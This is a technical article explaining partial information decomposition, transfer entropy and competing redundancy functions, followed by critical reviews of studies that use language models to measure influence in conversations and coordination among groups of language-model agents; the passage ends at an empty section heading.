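These lists form a lattice, an ordering in which any two entries have a closest entry above both and a closest one below both. One list is below another if every group in the higher list contains some group from the lower one. For example, {A}{C} is below {A}{CD}, because A contains A and CD contains C. Any information that A and C both provide is also provided by both A and the pair CD, so redundancy never decreases as we move up. With three sources, {A}{C}{D} is at the bottom and {ACD} is at the top. With two, {A}{C} is at the bottom, {A} and {C} are in the middle, and {AC} is at the top.

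The redundancy of a list includes everything below it. To find the part that belongs to the list itself, we start at the bottom and subtract:

part(list) = redundancy(list) − sum of all parts below it

In a three-agent AND, A, C and D toss coins and B plays 1 only if all three play 1. Each agent alone gives 0.138 bits about B, each pair gives 0.294 and all three give 0.544. I_min is 0.138 bits at the bottom of the lattice. It is also 0.138 for {A}{C}, {A}{CD} and {A}, so their parts are 0 after subtraction. For {AC}{AD}{CD}, I_min is 0.294, which leaves 0.294 − 0.138 = 0.156 bits that any pair provides but no single agent does. The lists {AC}{AD} and {AC} add nothing. At the top, 0.544 − 0.294 = 0.250 bits require all three agents. The three non-zero parts add up to the full 0.544 bits.

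When B copies A and A is the exclusive-or of C and D, the same procedure assigns the whole bit to {A}{CD}, the information available both from A alone and from C and D together. A's unique information is therefore 0, even though A's move fully determines B's.

Gutknecht and colleagues explain why a single redundancy function is enough to determine every part of the decomposition. With three sources, there are 18 unknown parts but only seven mutual informations, one for each source, each pair and the trio. The redundancy function provides the 11 missing values, one for each list in the lattice that contains more than one group of sources.

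A decomposition has 4 parts for two sources, 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and more than 7.8 million for six. In *The Fast Möbius Transform*, Jansma, Mediano and Rosas (2024) found a formula for the coefficient of each redundancy in each part, so a computer no longer has to build the lattice or solve the system of equations. They used it to decompose the information that five frequency bands of brain activity carry about the brain's large-scale organisation. Thousands of parts are still hard to interpret, and estimating them still takes as much data.

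Researchers also dispute whether the lattice works beyond two sources. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) argues that no lattice-based decomposition can make the parts add up correctly for every subset of three or more sources. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) also discusses this inconsistency.

### Two kinds of transfer entropy

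Transfer entropy needs only the two-source version. The sources are A's past and B's past, and the target is B's next state. Transfer entropy is what both pasts provide together minus what B's past provides alone:

T(A→B) = I(A past, B past; B next) − I(B past; B next) = U(A past) + S

Transfer entropy from A to B subtracts the information in B's past, which removes the redundant part and B's unique part and leaves A's unique information and the synergy. James and colleagues objected to this synergy term when they argued that conditioning is not subtraction. Lagged mutual information is U(A past) + R, so it shares only A's unique information with transfer entropy.

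Williams and Beer (2011), in *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer*, call the unique part state-independent transfer, because A's past provides it regardless of B's state. They call the synergy state-dependent transfer, because an observer must also know B's state to use that information.

In their example, A plays 0 or 1 by tossing a fair coin every round. If B's last move was 0, B copies A's last move. If it was 1, B copies A's last move with probability 1 − d and plays the opposite with probability d. At d = 0, B always copies A, and the 1 bit transferred is entirely state-independent. At d = 1, B plays the exclusive-or of A's last move and its own, and the 1 bit is entirely state-dependent. At d = 0.5, B copies A after a 0 and ignores A after a 1, so transfer entropy is 0.5 bits. A's move matches B's next move in 75 percent of rounds, which gives 0.189 bits of state-independent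 transfer. The other 0.311 bits depend on B's state.

The table applies the same split to some earlier examples. In every row, the limits on R allow only one value, so any redundancy function that keeps the parts non-negative gives the same result.

| Example | Lagged mutual information | Redundant | State-independent transfer | State-dependent transfer | Transfer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
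| B copies a persistent A one round late, A→B | 1 | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 |
| The same agents, B→A | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B plays the exclusive-or of A's and B's last moves, A→B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B copies A after a 0 and ignores A after a 1, A→B | 0.189 | 0 | 0.189 | 0.311 | 0.5 |
| Hidden driver C, A→B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The spurious 0.320 bits from the late copier back to A are entirely redundant, so transfer entropy removes them. A has no effect on B, but the hidden driver's 1 bit still counts as unique and state-independent because B's past does not provide it.

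If A does affect B, the distinction matters in control theory. Open-loop control means choosing actions without looking at the system's current state, and closed-loop control means choosing them in response to it. Williams and Beer prove that a system allows perfect open-loop control exactly when it allows perfect control with state-independent transfer alone. If B is a copier, someone who controls A can make B play 1 next by playing 1. If B plays the exclusive-or, the controller has to know B's last move and play the opposite. Without that knowledge, the controller cannot steer B, even though transfer entropy is 1 bit in both cases.

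*Modes of Information Flow* (2018) makes a similar split into "intrinsic" and synergistic flow without using PID. It doesn't require the flows to add up to a fixed total, because there is no conservation law for information.

### Heart, breath and several sources

Williams and Beer also reanalysed Schreiber's recordings of a sleeping patient's heart rate and breathing. They found state-independent transfer consistent with zero in both directions, so transfer entropy and lagged mutual information measured entirely different things in these recordings. Transfer from heart to breath was highest at low chest volume, somewhat lower at high volume, and lowest near the average.

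That pattern is good evidence of state dependence in this patient, but weaker evidence that there is no state-independent transfer. In a case adapted from Harder and colleagues, B makes two choices per round. One alternates between 0 and 1, and the other copies A's last move. The copying doesn't depend on B's state, but the whole bit of transfer counts as state-dependent under I_min and as state-independent under the function that Harder and colleagues propose. They also found that I_min tends to give more redundancy than their function when the target has many possible values, as chest volume does. More redundancy means less unique information, so this bias would push the estimate of state-independent transfer toward zero.

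The same method can split the transfer from two agents, A and C, to a third agent, B, after conditioning on B's past. If B copies A but C always takes the same action as A, the transfer is redundant, and only an intervention can show which of them B follows.

Partial information decomposition explains how the two versions of transfer entropy from A to B differ when a third agent, C, is also recorded. The version that ignores C measures A's unique transfer plus the redundant transfer, while the version that conditions on C measures A's unique transfer plus the synergistic transfer. If A and C always act identically and together predict B perfectly, conditioning each on the other gives a transfer entropy of 0 for both.

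For the sleeping patient, Williams and Beer used heart rate and blood oxygen as sources of information about breathing. The largest part of this information was unique to heart rate, with smaller redundant and synergistic parts of similar size. Blood oxygen had almost no unique transfer, so they concluded that heart rate could account for all of blood oxygen's apparent influence. But under I_min, a source has no unique information if it is less informative than the other about every outcome, even if the two provide different information. Blood oxygen may therefore have provided information about the patient's next breath that heart rate did not.

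## Choosing a redundancy function

I_min lost much of its support because of one simple case. In each round, A and C toss separate fair coins, and B makes two choices, copying A's result with the first and C's with the second. A and C each give 1 bit about B, and together they give 2 bits. Most researchers would say that each provides 1 bit of unique information, because A's toss reveals only B's first choice and C's toss reveals only the second.

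I_min instead gives a redundancy of 1 bit. B has four equally likely outcomes, and seeing A's move raises the probability of the one that occurs from 0.25 to 0.5, which is 1 bit of specific information. C's move does the same. The minimum is therefore 1 bit for every outcome, so the unique parts are 0 and the synergy is 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 bit. Harder and colleagues explain that I_min compares the amounts of information and ignores their content. For example, when B's outcome is (0, 1), A's move rules out the outcomes that begin with 1, and C's move rules out those that end with 0.

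They proposed a further axiom, the identity property, which requires the redundancy to equal the mutual information between the sources when B copies both. Suppose C now copies A's coin but makes a mistake in one round out of ten, so that A and C have 0.531 bits of mutual information. The identity property then requires 0.531 bits of redundancy, which leaves 0.469 bits of unique information for each source and no synergy. I_min still gives 1 bit of redundancy, however strongly the two coins depend on each other.

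### Minimum mutual information

A simpler function, minimum mutual information (MMI), takes the smaller of the two averages:

R = min{I(A;B), I(C;B)}

For the two-bit copy, MMI again gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. It also always sets at least one source's unique information to zero, because it counts all the information the less informative source provides about the target as redundant.

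MMI is well justified when A, C and B are jointly Gaussian and B is a single number. The less informative source is then related to B just as a noisier version of the other source would be. Observing it can never be better than observing the other, so it makes sense to give it no unique information. dit's documentation describes MMI as crude but correct for Gaussian variables. However, if B consists of two numbers, one a noisy copy of A and the other a noisy copy of C, MMI makes the same mistake as with the coins.

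Riedl and Rosas describe several recent language-model studies that use MMI, including one on groups of ten agents. One test in that study takes two agents' current moves as the sources and the pair of their next moves as the target, which closely resembles the two-bit copy. Suppose two agents ignore each other and each repeats its own last move nine times out of ten. Each agent's current move gives 0.531 bits about the pair of next moves, and the two current moves together give 1.062 bits. MMI splits this into 0.531 bits of redundancy and 0.531 bits of synergy, even though neither agent influences the other.

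The researchers repeated their analysis with I_min, but I_min gives the same 0.531 bits here, so agreement between the two functions is weak evidence. Their comparison with a null model that accounts for each agent's persistence is a better safeguard.

### Functions that compare content

Harder and colleagues compare how the sources change an observer's expectations about B. For each of A's moves, they take the probabilities of B's outcomes given that move. They replace these with the closest match, by Kullback-Leibler divergence, among all mixtures of the probabilities given C's moves. Only the information that remains after this replacement can be redundant. They repeat the calculation with A and C swapped and keep the smaller result.

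In the two-bit copy, seeing A play 0 determines B's first choice but not its second. Every mixture based on C's moves leaves B's first choice at even odds, so the closest match is the original distribution, with all four outcomes equally likely, and the redundancy is 0. With AND, where B plays 1 only if both A and C do, A's and C's moves change B's probabilities in the same way, so the replacement loses no information and the redundancy is 0.311 bits.

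Nils Bertschinger and colleagues start from unique information instead. Their function, from *Quantifying unique information* (2013), is usually called BROJA after its authors' initials. It considers every joint distribution Q that preserves A's joint probabilities with B and C's joint probabilities with B, while the relation between A and C may vary:

U(A) = min over Q of I_Q(A;B|C)

In the two-bit copy, B's outcome determines both sources' moves, so the actual distribution is the only candidate and U(A) is 1 bit. With AND, A and C always make the same move in one of the candidates. A then gives no information about B beyond what C gives, so U(A) is 0 and the redundancy is 0.311 bits. BROJA and the function of Harder and colleagues agree on both cases but differ on others.

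BROJA has a clear meaning in terms of decisions. If U(A) is 0, someone who must bet on B's move and can watch only one source will do at least as well watching C as watching A, whatever the bets pay. *Reconsidering unique information* (Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) restates the two assumptions that single out BROJA among non-negative decompositions. The first is that unique information depends only on each source's joint probabilities with B. The second is that those probabilities alone are never enough to establish that synergy is present.

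The first assumption is open to dispute. In an example from dit's documentation, A and C each play 1 in a quarter of rounds, never together, and B plays 1 whenever either does. BROJA gives 0.311 bits of redundancy, 0.689 bits of synergy and no unique information. Yet when A plays 1, A's move is enough to determine B's, while C's is not.

Griffith, Chong and colleagues (2013), in *Intersection Information Based on Common Randomness*, use a stricter test that counts information as redundant only if it comes from something A and C can each work out with certainty. Separate coins have nothing in common, so the redundancy is 0 for both the two-bit copy and AND. The test's weakness is its sensitivity to noise. If B and C both copy A's coin, the redundancy is 1 bit. If C makes a mistake in one round per thousand, playing 1 when A played 0, the redundancy drops to 0. C alone still gives 0.99 bits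 about B, so the synergy becomes 1 − 1 − 0.99 + 0 = −0.99 bits.

### Functions that work round by round

Ince's function, common change in surprisal, uses the local values of single rounds. For each round, it adds the local value of A's move to that of C's and subtracts the local value of both moves together. It counts the result only if the result and the three local values all have the same sign, so that the sources change the observer's surprise in the same direction.

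In the two-bit copy, the result is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 in every round. With AND, it is 0.415 + 0.415 − 0.415 = 0.415 when both sources play 0, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both play 1. When they differ, one source makes B's move less surprising and the other makes it more surprising, so the round counts as 0. The average is 0.25 × 0.415 = 0.104 bits, which matches the value in dit's documentation.

Ince's measure averages over the maximum-entropy distribution that meets certain constraints, and its value for AND depends on which constraints are chosen. The figure of 0.104 bits holds if the distribution preserves the joint probabilities of every pair of variables. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that preserves only each source's joint probabilities with B, which gives 0.242 bits. Redundancy can also fail to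 add when independent systems are combined. If the two AND sources and B also share a separate coin flip, one would expect 1.104 bits of redundancy, but dit gives 0.811.

Finn and Lizier split each local value in two:

log₂ [p(b|a) / p(b)] = log₂ [1 / p(a)] − log₂ [1 / p(a|b)]

The first term is the surprise at A's move, and the second is the surprise that remains for someone who knows B's move. This measure takes the smallest first term across the sources and, separately, the smallest second term, then subtracts the second from the first and averages the result. In the two-bit copy, the first term is always 1 bit and the second is always 0, so the redundancy is 1 bit, as with I_min.

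With AND, the first term is also always 1. In the three quarters of rounds where B plays 0, at least one source has played 0, so the second term is 0.585. When B plays 1, the second term is 0. The redundancy is therefore 1 − 0.75 × 0.585 = 0.561 bits. Each source provides only 0.311 bits, so each unique part is 0.311 − 0.561 = −0.25 bits. One can read a negative part as misinformation. For example, when A plays 1 and C plays 0, B plays 0, but A's move makes the observer less confident that it will.

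Abdullah Makkeh and colleagues ask what an observer would learn from being told only that A made its actual move, or C did, or both:

log₂ [p(b | A = a or C = c) / p(b)]

In the two-bit copy, this statement rules out one of B's four outcomes. The probability of the actual outcome rises from 1/4 to 1/3, which gives 0.415 bits of redundancy. With AND, the average redundancy is 0.123 bits. With exclusive-or, the statement leaves three combinations of moves, and only one produces B's actual move. The probability of that move falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so the redundancy is −0.585 bits. Each source then has 0.585 bits of unique information, although neither move alone gives any information about B, so this quantity does not measure what an observer could learn from one source.

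The table shows how each function divides the same totals, in bits. The last column shows which functions also cover three or more sources.

| Function | Copy: R | Copy: each U | Copy: S | AND: R | AND: each U | AND: S | Three or more sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I_min | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| MMI | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Harder and colleagues | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 | No |
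| BROJA | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| Griffith and colleagues | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.311 | 0.189 | Yes |
| Ince, as in dit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.104 | 0.208 | 0.292 | Yes |
| Finn and Lizier | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.561 | −0.25 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Makkeh and colleagues | 0.415 | 0.585 | 0.415 | 0.123 | 0.189 | 0.311 | Yes |

Riedl and Rosas describe MMI as an upper limit on every valid redundancy function. Finn and Lizier's redundancy value for the AND gate exceeds MMI, so the limit applies only to functions that keep the unique parts non-negative.

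### Requirements that conflict

No redundancy function can have all the properties that researchers want. Rauh and colleagues proved that with three sources, a function that satisfies the Williams and Beer axioms and the identity property cannot guarantee that every part of the decomposition is nonnegative. In their example, the sources A and C are coin tosses, the source D is their exclusive-or, and the target B is a copy of all three.

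1. Any two sources determine the third, so B's outcome carries the same information as any pair of sources. Any two sources are also independent. By the identity property, no two of them have any redundancy.
2. A is 1 bit of B's outcome, and C and D together determine A. By the identity property, A and the pair CD have 1 bit of redundancy. Everything below this in the lattice is 0, so the part {A}{CD} is 1 bit. By symmetry, {C}{AD} and {D}{AC} are also 1 bit each.
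3. These three parts add up to 3 bits. The redundancy of {AC}{AD}{CD} includes all of them but cannot exceed the 2 bits that the sources provide in total. Its own part is therefore at most 2 − 3 = −1 bit.

With two sources, BROJA satisfies the identity property and has no negative parts, but it cannot be extended to the three-source lattice without losing one of these properties.

Some recent papers attribute the problem to the rule that the parts must add up to the total. *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) argues that synergy is incompatible with this rule, and *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* replaces it for systems of three variables. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* constructs two systems that have different totals but the same parts under every axiom except the adding-up rule. However, the example from Rauh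 and colleagues is compatible with the rule if one part may be −1 bit, because the parts then add up to the correct total of 3 − 1 = 2 bits.

Matthias and colleagues showed that the conflict needs the identity property only for independent sources, and that it persists with any larger number of sources. They also found a conflict that arises with just two. It involves three properties that mutual information has:

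- No part is negative.
- Relabelling the outcomes, or listing B's choices in a different order, changes nothing.
- Redundancy obeys a chain rule. If B makes two choices, the redundancy about both equals the redundancy about the first plus the redundancy about the second once the first is known.

Suppose A and C each toss a coin, and B makes two choices, one copying A and the other taking the exclusive-or of A and C. If we start with the copy, C provides no information about it, so the redundancy is 0. Once we know the copy, A adds nothing about the exclusive-or, so the redundancy for that choice is also 0. If we start with the exclusive-or, neither A nor C alone provides any information about it, so the redundancy is again 0. But once we know the exclusive-or, A and C each determine the copy, so the redundancy for that choice is 1 bit. The total is therefore 0 or 1 bit, depending on which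 choice comes first.

Every redundancy function has to give up either the chain rule or non-negative parts. I_min, BROJA and the function of Harder and colleagues break the chain rule. The functions of Finn and Lizier and of Makkeh and colleagues keep it but allow negative parts. Ince's function breaks the chain rule and also allows negative parts. Finn and Lizier had used the same coins in an earlier proof and attributed the conflict to the identity property. But Matthias and colleagues show that non-negative parts and the chain rule together imply the identity property, so dropping it as a separate axiom doesn't remove the conflict.

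*Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (2026) proves a similar result for a chain rule on the sources. Under this rule, if an observer already knows D's move, the redundancy between the pairs AD and CD should be the information D provides plus the redundancy between A and C given D.

Suppose B and D each play 0 or 1 by tossing a fair coin, A plays 1 if at least one of them does, and C plays 1 only if both do. Take A with D as one source of information about B, and C with D as the other. D alone provides no information about B. If D plays 0, C must play 0, and if D plays 1, A must play 1, so either C or A adds nothing to D. The rule therefore gives a redundancy of 0. But without D, A and C provide 0.311 bits each about B and only 0.5 bits together. If no part of the decomposition is negative, A and C must have at least 0.123 bits of redundancy, and adding D to both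 cannot reduce it.

### Letting the question decide

Riedl and Rosas conclude that no function is best for every purpose and that researchers should choose one to suit their data and problem. Matthias and colleagues similarly suggest that a measure can justifiably break the chain rule if it has a convincing practical meaning, as BROJA does.

This works well when the question is precise. Suppose B's next move is 1 or 2 with equal probability. In each round, a coin flip determines whether A or C announces the move, and the other stays silent. Each source alone gives 0.5 bits about the move, and both together give 1 bit. BROJA gives 0.5 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy, while Finn and Lizier's function gives 0.5 bits of unique information from each source, with no redundancy or synergy. BROJA suits someone choosing one source to watch over many rounds, who has no reason to prefer A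 to C. Finn and Lizier's function suits someone asking whether the information in a particular round came from only one source.

Other questions, such as how often one agent copies another, have no matching function. In an example from Harder and colleagues, B copies A's last move with probability d and otherwise repeats its own. At d = 0.5, transfer entropy from A to B is 0.311 bits, and A's last move and B's last move each give 0.189 bits about B's next one. I_min, MMI, BROJA and the function of Harder and colleagues all count these 0.189 bits as redundant, so A has no unique information and all 0.311 bits of transfer entropy count as synergy. A's unique information stays at 0 unless d exceeds 0.5. These decompositions are therefore misleading about how often B copies A, which we could measure directly by setting A's moves ourselves.

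Redundancy also depends on the choice of target. Rauh and colleagues point out that under BROJA, the sources in the AND example have 0.311 bits of redundancy about B's move but none about a target that also includes the sources' own moves. Including more of the outcome in the target can therefore eliminate redundancy. Choosing a redundancy function to suit the question is a safeguard only if the researcher also fixes the sources, target and delay before seeing the results.

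### Practical advice

With two sources, requiring all parts of the decomposition to be non-negative limits the redundancy R. For the two-bit copy, this requirement allows any R from 0 to 1 bit.

When the limits are this far apart, we recommend reporting results under two functions that treat the two-bit copy differently. For discrete data, BROJA and MMI are a more useful pair than I_min and MMI, which share a fault. If a conclusion holds under only one function, the report should name that function and explain why it suits the question.

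For continuous data, MMI is reasonable if the variables are close to jointly Gaussian and the target is a single number. Otherwise the analyst needs a function with a continuous version, or has to bin the values to use one that applies only to discrete data.

More sources can be combined into two groups. BROJA can then measure, for example, the information that A provides and all the other agents together do not. For six or more sources, Riedl and Rosas suggest calculating only the parts of interest or a reduced decomposition, or using trios or the O-information instead.

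Short records create false synergy under every redundancy function. If A, C and B each choose among five moves at random for 1,000 rounds, each source appears to give roughly 0.012 bits about B, and both together roughly 0.069 bits. S − R is then about 0.046 bits instead of 0, whichever redundancy function is used.

Shuffling B's moves while keeping A's and C's aligned shows how large this bias is. But the shuffle removes all information about B, so it can't test whether a function has assigned real information to the right part of the decomposition. For example, I_min's 1 bit of synergy in the two-bit copy would easily pass a shuffle test.

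For discrete data, dit offers most of these functions through similar commands, including PID_WB for I_min, PID_BROJA, PID_CCS for Ince's function and PID_PM for Finn and Lizier's. Running the two-bit copy and AND examples first is a quick way to check which definition a package uses. A report on the AND example could read: "The sources jointly provide 0.811 bits. Under BROJA, redundancy is 0.311 bits and synergy is 0.5 bits. Under dit's version of Ince's function, redundancy is 0.104 bits and synergy is 0.292 bits."

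## Measuring influence in conversations and in teams of language models

Estimators that count moves need the same moves to recur, but people rarely repeat a sentence in a conversation. Earlier studies of social media got around this by reducing each message to a mix of topics or a toxicity score and calculating transfer entropy from those. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, calculate it from the full text instead and call the result semantic transfer entropy. They use a language model, which gives a probability to every possible next word and so can supply the two predictions that transfer entropy compares.

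### Scoring the same reply twice

Suppose A and B are talking and B has just replied. The language model reads the conversation and gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) of B's reply. It then scores the same reply again without access to A's recent turns. The estimate for that reply, in bits per token, is

[log₂ p(reply | all earlier turns) − log₂ p(reply | earlier turns without A's)] / number of tokens

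and the average over all of B's replies is the semantic transfer entropy from A to B.

If A asks whether B has children and B answers "Yes", the model might give that answer a probability of 0.4 when given the question and 0.05 without it. The estimate is log₂(0.4/0.05) = 3 bits. The question made the answer more predictable, but it didn't change B's mind about anything. The estimate describes the model's predictions, and a listener may be influenced by things the model can't use, or ignore things it does use.

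For the second scoring, the researchers keep A's turns in the text but mask the model's attention from B's new reply to those turns. Attention is the mechanism through which the model draws on earlier tokens. Deleting A's turns would shift the position of everything after them and change how the model represents B's earlier replies. With masking, however, the model still attends to A's turns when it processes B's earlier replies, so some of A's content can reach the prediction through those replies, which makes the estimate too low.

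### Rigid and flexible speakers

The first experiment used 3,000 conversations of 20 turns each, written by the language model GPT-5-nano. Two speakers started from opposing positions on art, politics, food, science or morality. The prompt made each speaker either cognitively flexible or cognitively rigid, meaning slow to change their thinking when faced with new information. Average transfer to the partner was 0.52 bits per token for flexible speakers and 0.46 for rigid speakers. In conversations between a flexible and a rigid speaker, the values were 0.51 and 0.45, a difference of 0.18 standard deviations.

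The listener's style had no overall effect on semantic transfer entropy (p = 0.92). It was slightly lower for rigid listeners than for flexible ones when the speaker was flexible, and slightly higher when the speaker was rigid. Since the prompt defined rigidity as difficulty in responding to new information, a measure of influence on the listener should have been lower for rigid listeners whatever the speaker's style. In this experiment, semantic transfer entropy reflects how the speaker writes more than how the listener responds.

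GPT-5-nano also wrote both sides of each conversation in a single response, so there were not two separate agents that could influence each other. Goodall and colleagues therefore present the experiment only as a check that the measure can detect a difference in style.

### Persuaders and their listeners

The second experiment used 300 real conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity. Transfer averaged 1.70 bits per token from persuader to persuadee and 0.05 in the other direction. The same imbalance appeared in 98 percent of conversations. Conditioning on the persuader's turns makes each token of the persuadee's reply about 3.2 times as probable on average. Conditioning on the persuadee's turns raises the probability of the persuader's tokens by only about 4 percent. Given the whole conversation, both speakers are about equally predictable, at roughly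 4 bits per token, so the imbalance doesn't arise simply because persuadees write more predictable text.

Turn order could explain part of it. The statistical model has no term for who spoke first, so if persuaders usually open the conversation, it can't separate their role from their position. (The supplement's regression table also lists lower transfer when the persuadee is the target, the opposite of the averages, probably because of a labelling mistake.)

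Position matters because of how masking works. In the essay experiment described below, Goodall and colleagues estimated that a single premise gave 0.84 bits of information per token when they deleted text and 6.68 when they masked it. All the masked estimates use the same baseline, a run with both premises masked, so the simplest explanation is that the model predicts very badly when a mask hides everything before the text it is scoring. Masking the messages of whoever opens a conversation likewise hides everything before the first reply.

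A persuadee has about 17 turns per conversation, so an extra 5.8 bits per token on the first turn would add about 0.3 bits to the average. The effect could also last beyond that turn, because language models tend to direct a lot of attention to the first few tokens of any text, whatever they are, and the mask hides the opening for as long as it falls within the 16-turn window. Goodall and colleagues argue that semantic transfer entropy avoids the problem because both scorings use text of the same length. But by their formulas, the masked essay runs were also equal in length.

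Two other results fit this explanation. Transfer from persuader to persuadee falls between the opening and the middle of the conversation, roughly when the opening leaves the window. In the artificial conversations, where the researchers left out the first five turns and alternated the starting speaker in mixed pairs, transfer was between 0.45 and 0.54 bits in every direction. But a real effect could also fall over time, because persuadees have little history of their own at first. Scoring the dialogues again without their opening turns, or with a neutral first sentence that always stays visible, would help distinguish these explanations.

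Semantic transfer entropy also did not predict whether persuasion worked. Of the 300 conversations, 220 ended in a donation, and the persuader's transfer entropy had no detectable relation to the outcome (p = 0.84). Two other language models gave the same result.

Transfer was lower in conversations where the persuader told a personal story (by 0.51 standard deviations), cited credentials (0.45), made a small request first (0.40) or explained how donating works (0.39). Goodall and colleagues suggest that such content is self-contained, so it does little to predict the reply. However, only personal stories and logical appeals keep a clear negative effect in the regression that includes all ten strategies and the length of each turn.

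The comparison is also between whole conversations, which differ in length. A longer conversation gives the persuader more chances to use any strategy, and its average transfer is lower if transfer falls after the opening. The regression controls for the length of turns but not their number. Low transfer isn't a sign of weak persuasion. Conversations that contained an explanation of how donating works had less transfer, but each additional explanation went with 28 percent higher odds of a donation.

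### Counselling sessions

The third experiment covered 110 high-quality and 23 low-quality sessions of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling in which the therapist draws out the client's own reasons for change. Experienced practitioners had annotated the sessions. Transfer from therapist to client averaged 1.62 bits per token in the low-quality sessions and 0.76 in the high-quality ones (p = 0.024). The difference makes sense if poor therapists steer the client more, since leading questions get predictable answers.

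Goodall and colleagues call the better sessions "client-driven", which overstates the result. Subtracting the reported imbalances gives a transfer from client to therapist of about 0.30 bits in good sessions and 0.19 in poor ones, so the therapist's turns predict more than the client's do in both kinds of session. Transfer from the therapist was also slightly lower when clients talked more about changing, but the correlation of −0.18 accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation. The turn-order problem may also apply here. If therapists usually speak first and poor sessions are shorter, the opening has more weight in the poor sessions' averages. Comparing session lengths would be an easy first check.

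### Premises and claims

For the fourth experiment, the researchers took 325 claims from student essays, each claim supported by exactly two premises, and split the information the premises give about the claim. Premises don't reply to each other, so the researchers could delete them instead of masking them. They used MMI as the redundancy function, although it tends to overstate redundancy and synergy. For comparison, they paired each claim with premises from other essays. The values are in bits per token.

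| Part | Premises from the same essay | Premises from other essays |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| Unique to the first premise | 0.20 | −0.22 |
| Unique to the second premise | 0.19 | −0.23 |
| Synergistic | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Total | 1.34 | 0.18 |

Goodall and colleagues conclude that premises contribute synergistic information, because their synergy of 0.32 bits is significantly above zero. But unrelated premises give even more. Goodall and colleagues explain that any two texts placed before a claim help the model a little, and that MMI counts this help as synergy when neither text is informative alone. This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, some of the 0.32 bits for real premises may come from the same effect.

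The arithmetic also inflates synergy when a premise makes the claim less probable. In one published example, the premises give −0.78 and +0.30 bits separately and 2.13 bits together. The calculation sets redundancy to zero and subtracts the separate values from the joint value. Subtracting −0.78 raises synergy, which comes out at 2.61 bits, more than the 2.13 bits the premises provide together. Using Ince's function instead of MMI reduces average synergy from 0.32 to 0.15 bits, and masking instead of deleting changes it to −0.09 bits.

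The evidence for redundancy is better. With each of three language models, measured redundancy was 5 to 38 times as high between premises from the same essay as between unrelated ones. The joint information minus the sum of the separate contributions, which can be calculated without a redundancy function, was −0.34 bits for two premises, −0.87 for three and −1.41 for four. Additional premises in these essays mostly repeat information about the claim that the others already provide.

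Across the four experiments, the three models agree on most directions but not on sizes:

| Bits per token | LLaMA 3.2-3B (main results) | Phi-3-mini | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible to rigid speaker | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Rigid to flexible speaker | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Persuader to persuadee | 1.70 | 1.70 | 2.61 |
| Persuadee to persuader | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Therapist to client, poor sessions | 1.62 | 1.19 | 1.75 |
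| Therapist to client, good sessions | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Redundancy of two premises | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Synergy of two premises | 0.32 | 1.21 | 0.81 |

The premises are mainly redundant with LLaMA and mainly synergistic with the other two models. All three models agree on persuasion and counselling, so those results aren't a quirk of one model, but they could still be an effect of masking, which all three runs used.

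PSIDyn's *Python Semantic Information Dynamics* documents the software for both measures. By default, the software's decomposition deletes sources and uses MMI. Ince's function is an option, so checking a result under both functions only requires changing one setting.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of ten language-model agents play a guessing game without talking to one another. In every round, each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents don't know the size of the group or what the others guessed. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

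Suppose the target is 83. If all ten agents search in the same way, they soon find that 8 is too low (a total of 80) and 9 is too high (a total of 90), then alternate between the two forever. To reach 83, the agents have to act differently from one another, for example with seven guessing 8 and three guessing 9.

Riedl told all the agents to search by halving the remaining range, and in the plain condition he gave them no other instructions. In the persona condition, each agent also had a character with a name, job and personality. In the third condition, the agents had characters and were also told to think about what the others might guess and to complement them. Riedl ran 200 groups per condition with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Success rates did not differ significantly among the conditions.

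### Comparing the group with its members

To look for synergy, Riedl measured each guess's distance from an equal share of the target and sorted these distances into high and low. The group's error is its total minus the target.

One test, called emergence capacity, uses two agents' current guesses as the sources of the decomposition and the pair of their next guesses as the target. A group's score is the median synergy over all 45 pairs of agents. The main analysis uses I_min, with MMI as a check. Both functions can give positive synergy for agents who ignore each other, so the score should be compared with a suitable baseline.

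The practical criterion needs no redundancy function. It asks whether a property V of the whole group predicts its own next value better than the members do:

score = I(V now; V next) − sum over agents of I(agent's guess now; V next)

Suppose the number of agents guessing high alternates between odd and even, but which agents guess high is random. Whether the number is odd or even in one round perfectly predicts whether it is odd or even in the next, while no single agent's guess helps, so the score is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If all ten agents instead guess high in one round and low in the next, the group's error perfectly predicts its next value, but so does each agent's guess, so the score is 1 − 10 = −9 bits. The score can therefore be negative even when there is synergy, if many agents carry the same information. In the experiments, V is the group's error.

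Another test measures how much information three agents' current guesses give about the group's next error, and how much of that information is lost when only the most informative pair of guesses is used.

Riedl compared the scores with several baselines. One swaps guesses between agents within a round, which keeps the group's total but breaks up any stable roles. Another shuffles blocks of two rounds, which keeps the agents aligned with one another but breaks up longer patterns over time, including each agent's own habits. To separate those habits from coordination, some analyses first remove a steady trend from each agent's guesses, and others subtract the behaviour of a simple binary-search program that does not take the other agents into account.

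### What the groups did

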